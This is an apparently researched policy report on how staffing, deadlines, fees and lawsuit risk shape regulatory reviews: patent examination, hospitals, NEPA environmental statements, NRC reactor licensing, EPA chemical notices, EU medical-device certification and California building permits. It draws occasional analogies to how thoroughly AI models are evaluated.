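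Without the last item, the savings come to $603 million, which is less than the cost. The lawsuit figure is also uncertain, and before discounting it ranges from $432 million to $2.3 billion a year, depending on how much money is at stake in a typical case. The calculation leaves out the harm that bad patents do outside court, such as higher prices and inventions that rivals abandon. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for more time. Overall, the estimates make more examination look worthwhile, though the margin on legal costs alone is thin.

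An older study, *Patent Examination Procedures and Patent Quality* by King, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, supports the same conclusion. It found that patents attract fewer legal complaints when examiners put more work into them, and that the savings in litigation may exceed the cost of the extra work. Fixed time allowances had kept examiners' hours per application largely constant as the workload grew, which protected the depth of review but made applicants wait longer.

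### Where one bad approval is expensive

Lemley's argument rests on four features of patents. Few patents matter, a mistake does little harm until someone enforces the patent, enforcement gives a well-funded opponent a reason to look for the mistake, and a court can cancel the patent. AI models share these features only partly. A handful of developers make the most capable models, and millions of people use each one. Somebody may discover a dangerous flaw by exploiting it. A developer can withdraw or patch a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded.

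Extra review time is easier to justify when a single error can be very costly. An extra month of testing that costs $1 million would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what an accident would cost or how much an extra month would reduce the risk. By comparison, a patent examiner's extra hours protect against a loss that Frakes and Wasserman put at about $235,000 for each patent in a lawsuit, and only about one application in eighty leads to a lawsuit.

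Part of Lemley's case does apply to AI evaluation. Reviewers shouldn't study everything equally hard, and AI evaluators are better placed than patent examiners to choose what to study closely. Nobody can tell in the first year which of 150,000 new patents will end up in court, but AI evaluators can use quick automated tests to decide where to look further, as UK AISI does with its tiers. Light review is also easier to defend when the developer can still fix the model after release and someone is monitoring how people use it.

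Duffy (2019), another law professor, objects to rational ignorance in principle. Deliberate ignorance fits poorly with American administrative law, which expects agencies to reach reasoned decisions, and with the history of the Patent Office, which has become more knowledgeable and more powerful over time.

### Hospital staff under load

Patent examiners get the same hours per case however long the backlog is, but hospital staff have more freedom to adjust. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, found that staff in both patient transport and heart and chest surgery worked faster as their load rose. A 20% higher load shortened each porter's trip by 30 seconds, and a 10% higher load in surgery shortened patients' stays by two days.

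The faster pace did not last. After long periods of heavy load, which the study calls overwork, staff slowed down. Each 1% increase in overwork lengthened a surgical patient's stay by about six hours, and a 10% increase was associated with a 2% rise in the likelihood of death. Such a queue is worse than the simple formula predicts, because the formula is based on a fixed working speed. Staff speed up during a short surge, which hides it, but a long surge slows them down and leaves less capacity to clear the queue.

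*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, which covers 203 California hospitals over two years, found a similar limit. Patients' stays grew longer as wards filled, until doctors began sending people home early to free beds. At very high occupancy, even early discharge stopped working. *Doctors Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) found that crowding in emergency departments delayed routine steps such as collecting laboratory samples, while staff changed their clinical behaviour to move patients through faster.

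How long patients stay in hospital and whether they die depend on how ill they are, and hospitals may be fullest when patients are sickest. The hospital results are therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than those from the patent study, which compares the same examiner before and after a promotion.

### Doctors near the end of a shift

Emergency doctors often stay after a shift ends to finish with their patients, so a patient who arrives late in the shift can cut into their own time. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan (2018) found that doctors accepted fewer new patients near the end of a shift. They also spent less time on those they did accept, ordered more tests for them, and admitted more of them to the hospital, which raised the cost of care.

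This is the most direct evidence that a reviewer short of time may ask for more. A doctor with a free hour can order one test and use the result to decide whether another is necessary, while a doctor who wants to leave soon can order several at once, or admit the patient and let the ward work out what is wrong. Ordering takes the doctor very little time, and most of the burden falls on the laboratory, the hospital and the patient. Mashaw described the same trade-off in government agencies.

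Chan found that, shortly after their normal finishing time, doctors were in effect willing to spend more than six times their own hourly wage in hospital resources for each hour they saved. He also found that doctors turn away new patients near the end of a shift at roughly the best rate, given how they behave with the patients they accept. This agrees with the queueing result that an operator with too little time should skip some tasks entirely.

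*Haste or Waste?* (Silver, 2020) also studied emergency doctors short of time, but found the opposite effect on the number of tests. The doctors' colleagues changed frequently from shift to shift. Doctors working beside a faster group sped up too, but they ordered fewer tests and spent less money, and more of their patients died.

The difference probably depends on how a request affects the reviewer's own workload. A doctor trying to keep pace with colleagues all day has to wait for each test result, so every test slows them down. A doctor about to leave wants to finish the last few cases, and ordering every test at once helps them finish sooner. Patent examiners are more like the first doctor, because each rejection commits them to reading a reply, and the law lets them end the case by granting the patent. A regulator that can pause its review deadline by requesting a document is more like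 the second.

Chan's doctors ordered extra tests to protect their leisure, though the tests may also have protected them from complaints. His findings therefore do not show that fear of blame makes reviewers ask for more. The mechanism needs only a reviewer who is short of time and can pass the work to someone else.

Hospitals also offer some evidence for a version of the spare-time explanation. In an earlier paper, Chan compared two systems in an emergency department, one in which nurses assigned patients to doctors and one in which doctors divided the patients among themselves. When nurses assigned patients, doctors kept existing patients longer if they expected new ones to arrive, since a doctor who looks busy is less likely to receive another. Doctors who divided the patients themselves did this less because they could see how busy their colleagues really were. A reviewer can therefore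 spend longer on a file than it requires in order to avoid the next one.

### From single reviewers to teams

A full-time patent examiner who spends 19 hours on each application could decide about a hundred a year. An AI evaluator may test a dozen models, working with many other people for days or weeks on each. The patent and hospital studies measure how one person judges small, repeated cases, and it is uncertain how far a team behaves the same way. Colleagues can catch a tired reviewer's mistake, but each may also assume that somebody else has checked.

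Patent examiners seem to recover from a cut in hours by learning from similar cases over years. AI evaluators have less chance to learn this way, because each new model may need new tests. Patent examiners who run out of time are also legally required to approve the application, so rushed reviews show up as more approvals. An AI evaluator that cannot approve or refuse anything would instead produce a less thorough report, and outsiders would find that harder to notice.

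AI safety reviews are also too few for the same kind of study. Frakes and Wasserman could detect a drop in quality because they had over a million decisions and two foreign offices to compare them with. Serious accidents are rare, so an evaluator that reviews a dozen models a year could work under heavy pressure for a long time without any measurable change in outcomes. It can still use the method on a smaller scale by having a second team spend much longer on a few of the same models and count the flaws the first team missed.

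## Environmental review: staffing, page counts and delay

Environmental review in the United States resembles AI model testing more closely than patent examination does. A team of specialists spends months or years on one project, then writes a long report that cannot by itself stop the project. People have complained about the length of these reports for decades. Some blame thin staffing and others blame fear of lawsuits, and several recent reforms may eventually show which explanation is right.

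### Three levels of review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in effect since January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they plan to do, such as selling timber, building a road or approving a company's mine on public land. An agency that has studied the effects properly may still choose the most damaging option.

The depth of the study depends on how much harm the agency expects. The lightest level, a categorical exclusion, covers kinds of work that agencies have already found to be normally harmless, such as routine building maintenance. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment, which leads either to a finding that the effects are not significant or to a full study.

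The full study is an environmental impact statement. The agency announces it in a public notice of intent and asks for comments on what to examine. It publishes a draft that compares the plan with alternatives, including doing nothing, and then answers another round of comments in a final statement. The agency states what it will do in a separate record of decision.

Very few projects get a full impact statement. The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) estimates that about 99% of reviews end at the two lighter levels, exclusions and assessments. The Forest Service keeps unusually complete records, and *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, 2022) analysed 41,194 of its decisions from 2004 to 2020. Exclusions made up 81.2%, assessments 16.7%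 and impact statements 2.1%. The data omit eighteen kinds of exclusion that need no written decision, so the true share of impact statements is below 2.1%.

### How long reviews take

According to the Council on Environmental Quality, impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the notice of intent to the final statement, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41% of the 2024 statements took two years or less, up from 24% in 2019.

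A few reviews take far longer than most, which pulls the average well above the median. Fifteen of the 1,903 statements finished since 2010 took between 13 and 14 years. For statements from 2010 to 2018, measured to the record of decision, the average was 4.5 years and the median 3.5, so critics and defenders of the law can both cite a correct figure.

The Forest Service records show a similar spread at every level of review.

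| Days from start to decision | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 30 | 54 | 112 | 245 | 481 |
| Environmental assessment | 133 | 235 | 445 | 779 | 1,306 |
| Impact statement | 395 | 595 | 1,007 | 1,585 | 2,415 |

Decision times overlap a good deal between levels of review. Ruple and colleagues found that 16% of assessments took longer than the median impact statement, and 11% of exclusions took longer than the median assessment. Moving a project to a lighter level of review therefore doesn't guarantee a quick decision.

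*US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, 2020) covers 33,976 decisions from 2005 to 2018, using much the same records. The median review, across all levels, took 131 days. The Black Hills National Forest wrote the most impact statements, 24, and averaged 1.6 years on each, while six forests that wrote few statements averaged more than six years. Practice may make a team faster, but the Black Hills may also have simpler projects or consult people less.

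The Council counts each review in the year it ends, so its 2024 figures mostly cover reviews that began in 2021 or 2022, before Congress set deadlines in June 2023. The median review time had already fallen to 2.5 years by 2021, so most of the improvement since 2019 came before the deadlines.

### How long the documents are

Federal rules from 1978 recommended that the text of a final environmental impact statement normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for projects of unusual scope or complexity (Council on Environmental Quality, *Fact Sheet*, 2020). Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, not counting appendices (Council on Environmental Quality, *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)*, 2020).

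Those counts cover only six years, so they can't show when the growth happened, but they do show that statements grow during a review. Drafts averaged 575 pages, and final versions were 86 pages, or 15%, longer. Agencies have to answer the comments they receive on a draft, and their answers are more likely to add text than remove it. This is a small version of the ratchet that Bardach and Kagan described.

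The Government Accountability Office (2014), the audit body of Congress, found that most agencies don't track the number, cost or benefits of their NEPA reviews. The Department of Energy, an exception, tracked what it paid contractors. From 2003 to 2012, it paid them a median of $1.4 million per impact statement. The average was $6.6 million because a few statements cost far more. These figures exclude the time of the department's own staff, which a study of reviewers' capacity would need most.

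A Senate bill would require the Council on Environmental Quality to publish staff hours and contractor costs for environmental reviews every year, according to Congress Docket's *CEQ annual report on NEPA's impact on projects*.

### Thin staff, unstable budgets and slow applicants

Ruple and colleagues tried to predict the length of Forest Service reviews using the level of review, starting year, region and activities involved. These factors together explained only 25% of the variation, and the level of review accounted for most of that. To explain the rest, they turned to government audits and 2018 public meetings where the agency's staff and partners discussed the causes of delay.

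The most common complaint was a shortage of staff. Between 1998 and 2015, the number of Forest Service employees who did not work on fires fell from more than 17,500 to about 10,000, while the number who did rose from about 5,000 to more than 11,000. Staff also moved often, partly because the agency expected people to relocate for promotion, and a new team leader had to learn the project from the beginning. According to Fleischman and colleagues, the agency had one employee qualified to inspect and manage 967 leases for communication towers in 2011.

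Funding was also unpredictable. When a bad fire season used up the firefighting budget, the agency took funds from other programmes, and Congress often repaid them late or only in part. Ruple and colleagues show how a short interruption can cause a long delay. If a project needs a survey of a rare plant in flower, and the botanist spends those few weeks at a fire, the survey has to wait a year. Average staffing figures would not show this problem, just as annual averages do not show the busiest month for AI evaluators.

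Applicants cause some of the delay. The Bureau of Land Management, which reviews applications to drill for oil and gas on federal land, records how long it works on each file and how long it waits for the company to send information. Both count towards the length of the review. In nine of the ten years for which it published figures, the bureau spent more time waiting than reviewing, and in some years almost twice as much. But the figures do not show whether its requests were necessary, and waiting time would also rise if overloaded reviewers asked for documents they did not need.

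The Forest Service also started fewer projects. Fleischman and colleagues found that the agency started 2,716 exclusions in 2005 and 1,218 in 2018, while new impact statements fell from more than 60 a year to 19. They thought the most likely causes were flat budgets, retirements and the growing cost of fires.

Morgan, Niccolucci and Berg (2021), in *Response to the journal of forestry article*, disagreed, finding that the budgets supporting these reviews had been flat or rising and that the agency completed more of some kinds of work even as it wrote fewer reviews. In extracts posted by Sharon (2021) on a forest policy blog, they suggest that each review now covers more land. Fleischman (2021), in *Response to the Response to the Journal of Forestry Article*, replied that their data showed flat budgets at best. A flat budget buys fewer specialists each year as salaries rise, so the two sides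 are closer on money than they seem. They disagree more about whether fewer reviews means less work.

### Lawsuits and defensive length

The other explanation is that agencies write long statements to protect themselves in court. Opponents of a project can sue on the ground that the agency ignored an effect or an alternative, and a court can send the statement back. A longer statement leaves fewer gaps to challenge. At the 2018 meetings, people from every Forest Service region mentioned fear of lawsuits, and the national summary described staff "bulletproofing" their documents. It also noted that the size of an analysis often didn't match the size of the project.

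The lawsuit rate depends on which reviews a researcher counts. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) found one lawsuit for every 450 NEPA decisions over thirteen years of federal cases, but most of those decisions were categorical exclusions that nobody had a reason to challenge.

| Reviews counted | Share that led to a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| All federal NEPA decisions | 0.2% |
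| Forest Service assessments, 2005–2018 | 2% |
| Forest Service impact statements, 2005–2018 | 12% |
| Impact statements for large transport and energy projects, 2010–2018 | 28% |

The two Forest Service figures come from Fleischman and colleagues. A later *Erratum* corrected their total of 292 lawsuits but left the main conclusions unchanged. Morgan and colleagues put the share for impact statements at about 15%. Among the large transport and energy projects, opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

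With a 12% chance of a lawsuit for each impact statement, someone who works on ten has a 72% chance that at least one will end up in court, if the risks are independent. Of the 241 Forest Service cases that had ended, the agency won 67%, lost 21% and settled 12%. If impact statements do as well in court as other reviews, the agency loses a case over about one in forty of them.

Fear of lawsuits also affects which kind of review an agency chooses. Ruple and colleagues cite a study of Forest Service decisions on recreation and roads between 2003 and 2007, which found that the threat of a lawsuit influenced the choice between an assessment and a full statement more than the expected damage did. Assessments and statements held up equally well in court. The longer document could still have given some legal protection, because agencies probably wrote full statements for the most contested projects.

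The low overall rate of lawsuits is not good evidence against the litigation explanation either, because defensive writing, if it works, would itself keep the rate low. Planners also avoid lawsuits by proposing smaller projects, a loss that page counts don't measure.

The threat of a lawsuit doesn't always slow a review. Among the large infrastructure projects, energy projects with more private money faced more lawsuits than publicly funded transport projects but got their permits faster, perhaps because private developers push harder for a decision.

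### The argument over procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made the broadest case against defensive review in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He argued that American lawyers treat procedure as the source of an agency's legitimacy and seldom consider its drawbacks. Every additional study, hearing or ground for a lawsuit takes staff time away from the agency's main work and gives well-funded opponents another way to stall. Procedure favours the status quo, because an agency must complete it to act but not to do nothing. Bagley wanted lawyers to judge each procedure by what it achieves, not to abolish procedure altogether.

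Defenders of environmental review say it has achieved a lot. Fleischman and colleagues describe how NEPA forced the Forest Service, which had mainly employed foresters, to hire other specialists and listen to people outside the timber industry. In the 1980s, citizens' lawsuits stopped logging in parts of the Pacific Northwest and led the agency to manage forests as whole ecosystems. Ruple and colleagues cite earlier research on oil and gas projects, which found that environmental damage fell more between the draft and final statements in reviews that compared more than four alternatives. Projects with many alternatives may have had more damage to remove, but the finding suggests some extra analysis changes decisions.

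The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of pages. Analysis of an additional alternative can change what an agency does, so it passes the test for justified scope, but fifty pages of earlier work restated in case a judge asks for it usually fails it. Bagley's argument is strong against pages written for a judge and weaker against pages on alternatives. Nobody has measured how much of a typical 447-page statement is of each kind.

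Defenders also argue that reviews get the blame for delays with other causes. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes cutting back the law, concluded that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the life of a project. Ruple and colleagues cite a comparison of about 600 rules protecting the habitat of endangered species, in which the rules that needed NEPA review were finished 93 days sooner on average than those that didn't. This may be because review forces an agency to organise its work, but the comparison covers only one kind of rule.

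### What these records cannot prove

Ruple and colleagues take their low figure of 25% as a sign that causes outside NEPA, such as thin staffing, explain much of the delay. The figure does not establish this, because the other 75% includes everything they did not measure, such as staffing, slow applicants, public opposition, lawsuits and the difficulty of each project. Even two timber sales with the same label can need very different amounts of study. The records include neither the number of staff on a review nor the length of the document, so they cannot show how the two are related.

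The testimony about staffing may also be biased, because most of it comes from people who work for the agency or with it. Niskanen would expect officials to explain delays in ways that justify a larger budget. They may still be right, and staff numbers did fall. Many of the same people testify about lawsuits, which are a more comfortable explanation for them than poor management.

The two explanations are also linked, because lawsuits take specialists away from other reviews and a rushed statement is easier to challenge in court. The Forest Service finishes impact statements faster than other agencies that produce many of them, and opponents sue it more often. Ruple and colleagues could not tell whether the speed led to the lawsuits.

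The records are some evidence against the spare-time explanation. The Forest Service took longer to finish assessments while it was losing staff other than firefighters and starting fewer reviews, so spare time is an unlikely reason for the delay. But a longer review doesn't necessarily involve more requirements, and interruptions could explain the entire slowdown.

Wildfires allow a better test, because they take staff and money from some forests and not others, for reasons unrelated to the reviews under way there. Researchers could compare the length and duration of reviews in forests that reassigned botanists during a bad fire season with those of reviews in forests that didn't. They could also compare reviews from before and after 2020, when Congress began funding bad fire seasons separately. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the Forest Service did not track these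 effects nationally.

### Page limits and deadlines since 2023

In June 2023 Congress turned the old recommendations into law. The law limits impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and assessments to 75. It gives agencies two years to finish a statement and one year to finish an assessment. An agency that needs longer can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, and an applicant can ask a court to set a new date for a late review. A missed deadline therefore leads to more time for the review, rather than the automatic approval that some permit laws provide.

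Agencies can meet both limits by moving work elsewhere. The page limit does not cover citations or appendices, so an agency can cut its main text to 150 pages by moving technical studies into appendices. A shorter main text may help readers, but the specialists still have just as much to write.

The time limit also leaves out some of the work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the clock starts at the earliest of several events, including the day the agency tells an applicant that its application is complete. An agency can ask for surveys and studies before that day, and the time they take doesn't count toward the limit. The Council has since withdrawn this rule, but the 2023 law has the same starting points. ACORE, a trade association for renewable energy companies, complains that official figures leave out the work companies do before they apply.

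Official data cannot yet show whether the limits reduced the work or moved it elsewhere. The page counts stop at 2018, the last year in the Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Length Report*. The Council's report on durations ends with 2024, when the deadline was less than two years old, and says it was too early to measure the effect. A fair test would count appendices and time the process from a company's first contact with the agency to the record of decision. Half of these records came more than 2.8 months after the final statement, although the required wait is only 30 days.

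A short review time can be misleading. In April 2025, the Interior Department announced a faster procedure for some energy and mining projects, with about 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 for an impact statement. In May it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review, which covered only the last step. The company had submitted its plan about a year earlier, and the site had been a mine before.

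### The Supreme Court, paid speed and staff cuts

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court rejected it, partly because the regulator had not studied enough of the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The statement's length did little to protect it in the appeals court, because an opponent only has to find one gap.

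The Supreme Court reversed the decision without dissent. It told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail a statement needs, and held that agencies do not have to study the effects of separate projects. Justice Kavanaugh accepted the litigation explanation in his opinion, writing that aggressive courts had led cautious agencies to produce ever longer statements.

It will be hard to tell how the ruling affects the length and speed of reviews, because the Council withdrew its government-wide rules the same year, agencies rewrote their own procedures, and many of them lost staff. Without those changes, the ruling would have been a good test, since it lowered the risk of losing in court without adding staff. Statements begun after May 2025 would be shorter if fear of lawsuits drives length, and would take about as long as before if staffing drives delay.

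A law signed in July 2025 also lets a project's sponsor pay 125% of the expected cost of its review in return for a shorter deadline of six months for an assessment or a year for an impact statement. For an impact statement expected to cost $1.4 million, the Energy Department's old median, the fee would be $1.75 million. Most agencies have never recorded what their reviews cost, so they have little basis for setting the fee.

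This fee resembles the FDA's more than the patent office's, since the sponsor pays whether or not the agency approves the project. But drug fees pay for additional reviewers. Unless the environmental fee does too, a paid review can go faster only by moving ahead of other reviews, and sponsors who did not pay will wait longer. A sponsor can also write the document itself and pay 125% of the cost of supervising the work. This saves agency staff the most time, but it leaves them checking an analysis by a company that wants approval.

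Meanwhile, the government cut the workforce that has to meet these deadlines. The Forest Service dismissed thousands of recently hired employees in February 2025, took many of them back after legal challenges, and then lost others who accepted offers to resign. If the capacity explanation is right, reviews should become slower or less thorough in the offices that lost the most staff. Where the deadline is fixed, they would mainly become less thorough, as happened with patent examiners.

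Early figures on all these changes will probably make reviews look faster than they are. If the median stays at its 2024 level of 2.2 years, half of the impact statements begun just after the Supreme Court's decision will still be unfinished in the summer of 2027, and any earlier count of completed statements will include only the faster ones. Ruple and colleagues left out every project started after 2016 for this reason, although their records ran to the end of 2020. The Council has suggested survival analysis, a statistical method that includes unfinished reviews by using the time they have taken so far.

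## Permit backlogs: nuclear plants, chemicals, medical devices and buildings

Thin staffing, lawsuits and slow applicants all delay environmental reviews, and their effects are hard to separate. Four other permit systems each show one mechanism more clearly. American nuclear regulators bill applicants by the hour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide on five times as many new chemicals with about the same staff. The European Union raised its standards for medical devices before it had approved enough reviewers. California lets some builders go ahead when a city is late in reviewing their permits.

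### Nuclear reactors and hourly fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. A company that asks for a review pays for the staff time, at $318 an hour in fiscal year 2025. Operating power plants cover most of the rest through annual fees.

Because Congress sets the NRC's budget in advance, billing by the hour gives the agency less incentive to prolong reviews than applicants claim. If reviewers spend another 1,000 hours on a new reactor, the applicant owes $318,000 more and the operating plants owe about that much less, but the NRC has no more to spend. Hourly billing still removes one reason to limit questions, since an extra question costs the reviewing office nothing. Managers can also cite the billed hours when they ask for next year's staff, as Niskanen would expect.

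NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, has been through the process twice. According to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*, by 2020 it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million labour hours, equivalent to about a thousand people working for a year, compiling information for its first application. If NRC staff had spent an illustrative 200,000 hours on the review, the bill at the 2025 rate would have been $64 million, about an eighth of NuScale's spending. An applicant's main cost is producing the evidence, although careful engineers would have done some of that work anyway.

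The first review took 42 months, as planned. The NRC accepted the application for a second, more powerful version in July 2023 and approved it in May 2025, after 22 months. NRC (2025) described that review as ahead of schedule and under budget. Hourly billing applied both times, so it can't explain why the first review took almost twice as long. Reviewers already knew much of the second design, which NuScale had based on the first. They also sorted its chapters by the effort each needed and allowed 8, 12 or 16 months for the first phase of work on each, according to the NRC's project page. Part of the improvement is due to the 22 months excluding the time between NuScale's submission and the NRC's acceptance, which was about seven months.

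The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, lowered the NRC's hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors, who have paid $148 an hour since October 2025. In the illustration above, the discount would save $34 million, which is small compared with $500 million, and it gives the NRC no reason to use fewer hours. The act also sets a 25-month timetable for some applications that use an already certified design at or next to an existing nuclear site.

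A presidential order of May 2025 went further, telling the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within 12, and to finish writing the new rules by November 2026. Caps on the hourly fees are meant to enforce the deadlines. The order came out only five days before NRC staff completed their evaluation of NuScale's second design, so it did not cause that review to finish quickly.

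A cap makes the hourly fee almost a fixed fee, because the NRC cannot bill for hours beyond it. In Tong and Rajagopalan's comparison, fixed fees lead a provider to serve more customers and spend less time on each, and the cap should have the same effect. A reactor isn't approved automatically when its review runs late, which limits the risk of approving an unsafe one. But reviewers near the cap could still ask fewer questions than they should, or require more information before they accept an application and the clock starts.

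### Chemicals and a wider mandate

Before 2016, a company that wanted to make a new chemical in the United States notified the EPA and waited 90 days. If the agency did nothing, the company could start production. The EPA made formal decisions on about 20% of notices and dropped the rest from further review. A 2016 amendment to the Toxic Substances Control Act requires the EPA to decide on every new chemical before anyone can make it, still within 90 days. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* puts the increase in workload at about fivefold. The increase in staff hours was probably smaller, because staff had already screened the chemicals they dropped.

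According to the Government Accountability Office's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its full reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. In most of those years, more than two-thirds took over six months. The office that does the reviews had about 300 full-time staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, but the EPA estimated that the office needed 374. In June 2022, the division for new chemicals had two human health assessors.

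The EPA disputes that it missed these deadlines because, in almost every case, the company had agreed to a "voluntary suspension" of the 90-day clock. A company may have little choice but to agree if the alternative is a decision based on an incomplete file. Deadline statistics that exclude suspended days would therefore make the agency look punctual while leaving out most of the wait.

EPA officials blamed a lack of money and staff for the delays. GAO agreed that the agency was short of staff but also blamed poor planning. Officials later admitted that the hiring targets the EPA set in March 2021 were out of date, and the agency had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping specialists. A reorganisation in October 2020 permanently moved about 15% of the new-chemicals reviewers to work on chemicals already on sale. Senior staff had to spend a long time training newly hired scientists,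 so hiring slowed reviews at first.

Companies caused some of the delay. When a company sends missing data late, reviewers often have to redo their risk assessment, which can add months. From October 2024 to March 2025, 80 of the 258 assessments the programme completed were this kind of rework. The EPA had no money or staff to spare for guidance telling companies what to send, so the staff shortage also caused some of the incomplete files.

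The 2016 law also required the EPA to evaluate chemicals already in use. The agency finished nine of the first ten evaluations two to seven months late, then reopened them in 2021. The originals had assumed that workers always wear the right protective equipment, and some had ignored exposure through air and water. EPA officials said the changes would make the evaluations fit the law better and reduce the risk of lawsuits. An industry group objected that the EPA had made wrong assumptions about workplaces. Dropping the assumption about equipment changed some conclusions for eight of the ten chemicals, so the extra work could affect decisions even though it was done partly to avoid lawsuits.

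The EPA's later figures show how the backlog of new chemicals shrank and then grew again.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Notices finished, including withdrawals | Allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 |
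| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 |
| 2025 | 175 | 148 | 27 |

An EPA official who helped run the programme recalled that the backlog fell from 500 applications in 2019 to 200 in 2021 (Rizzuto, *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*). The table is consistent with that. Staffing hardly changed, but companies sent half as many notices as before, and the EPA allowed 66% of the chemicals it finished with in 2019 onto the market without restrictions, compared with 14% in 2023. Several EPA scientists later complained that managers had pressed them to play down risks in the earlier period. The chemicals may also have been safer in some years than in others, so the percentages alone don't show which standard was right.

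The backlog had grown to 446 notices by November 2025, of which 144 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an agreement. At the 2025 rate, clearing all 446 would take three years even if no new notices arrived. By late May 2026, 453 were pending and 307 of them were more than a year old, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby group. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, which also counts small-volume chemicals with a shorter procedure, reports a slight fall, from 584 cases in January to 571 in June. It also reports that the EPA had a court-approved deadline to finish eleven evaluations of existing chemicals in 2026 and had completed one by June. These evaluations compete with new chemicals for specialists, and a court can enforce their deadline.

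### Medical devices and too few reviewers

In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies check most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. Confidence in this system fell after 2010, when a French company was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. The EU responded with the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021 and requires more clinical evidence and closer monitoring.

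The new rules also required notified bodies, the firms that check devices, to win approval again, even if they had done the work for years. Each approval required an inspection by national and EU officials. Team-NB, the firms' trade association, reports in its *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) that 18 notified bodies had approval in 2020, the year before the rules took effect, and 36 had it in 2022. Devices already on sale also needed new certificates, so a one-time wave of old products arrived when there were fewest reviewers.

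By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024, according to *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022). In March 2023 the EU extended the old certificates until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by that September. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest rise in any period the EU's survey covers. The extension prevented a sudden shortage but brought many applications forward to the same few months.

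The latest figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed all 53 notified bodies. By February 2026 they had received 32,898 device applications and issued 18,010 certificates, a much higher ratio of certificates to applications than in 2022. Waits are still long. After signing a contract, 62% of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a company's quality system. When they also certify a product, 51% take that long and 31% take 19 to 24 months. These percentages count notified bodies rather than applications, so a few large bodies could make the typical wait longer or shorter.

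A year earlier, the waits had been about the same. Approving more notified bodies increased the number of certificates but did not make each review quicker, partly because notified bodies control only part of the time to certification. ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports that manufacturers accounted for 58% of that time and notified bodies for 42% in the February 2025 survey. In 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of their applications arrived complete. Lack of staff now accounts for only 30 of the 524 reasons they gave for refusing applications, while 131 refusals concerned incomplete files.

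The shortage and the stricter rules also affected which devices companies sell. More than half of the EU's device companies have cut their product range because of the new rules, according to an EY study described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. That figure is a share of companies, not of devices. Some of the dropped products may have sold too little to justify a new clinical study, and a few may have been unsafe. But old devices that companies drop never appear in the backlog, so the backlog can shrink because applicants have given up.

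### Building permits and automatic approval

California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 gives cities 30 days to decide whether a development application is complete. If a city doesn't reply in time, the application counts as complete. The city must then approve or reject the project within 60 days of finding that it is exempt from environmental review or would do no significant environmental harm. If the project needs a full environmental report, the city has up to 180 days after certifying the report. If the city misses the deadline, the project is approved automatically.

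In practice, automatic approval is hard to get. The main deadline starts running only after environmental review, which has its own time limits but no automatic approval. The public must also have had notice of the project. If the city has not given notice, the applicant can, but the notice must include a warning that the project will be approved unless the city acts. The city then gets another 60 days, during which it can still refuse the project.

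There seems to be no statewide count of automatic approvals, but applicants appear to win them rarely and sometimes only in court. In 2021 an appeals court held that the state's Coastal Commission had approved work on a group of beachfront mobile homes in San Clemente by failing to decide in time. The owners had applied years earlier. In 2023, when the automatic approval law had been in force for more than 45 years, the state's housing department reviewed data showing that the average housing project in San Francisco took 523 days to get planning approval and another 605 to get building permits.

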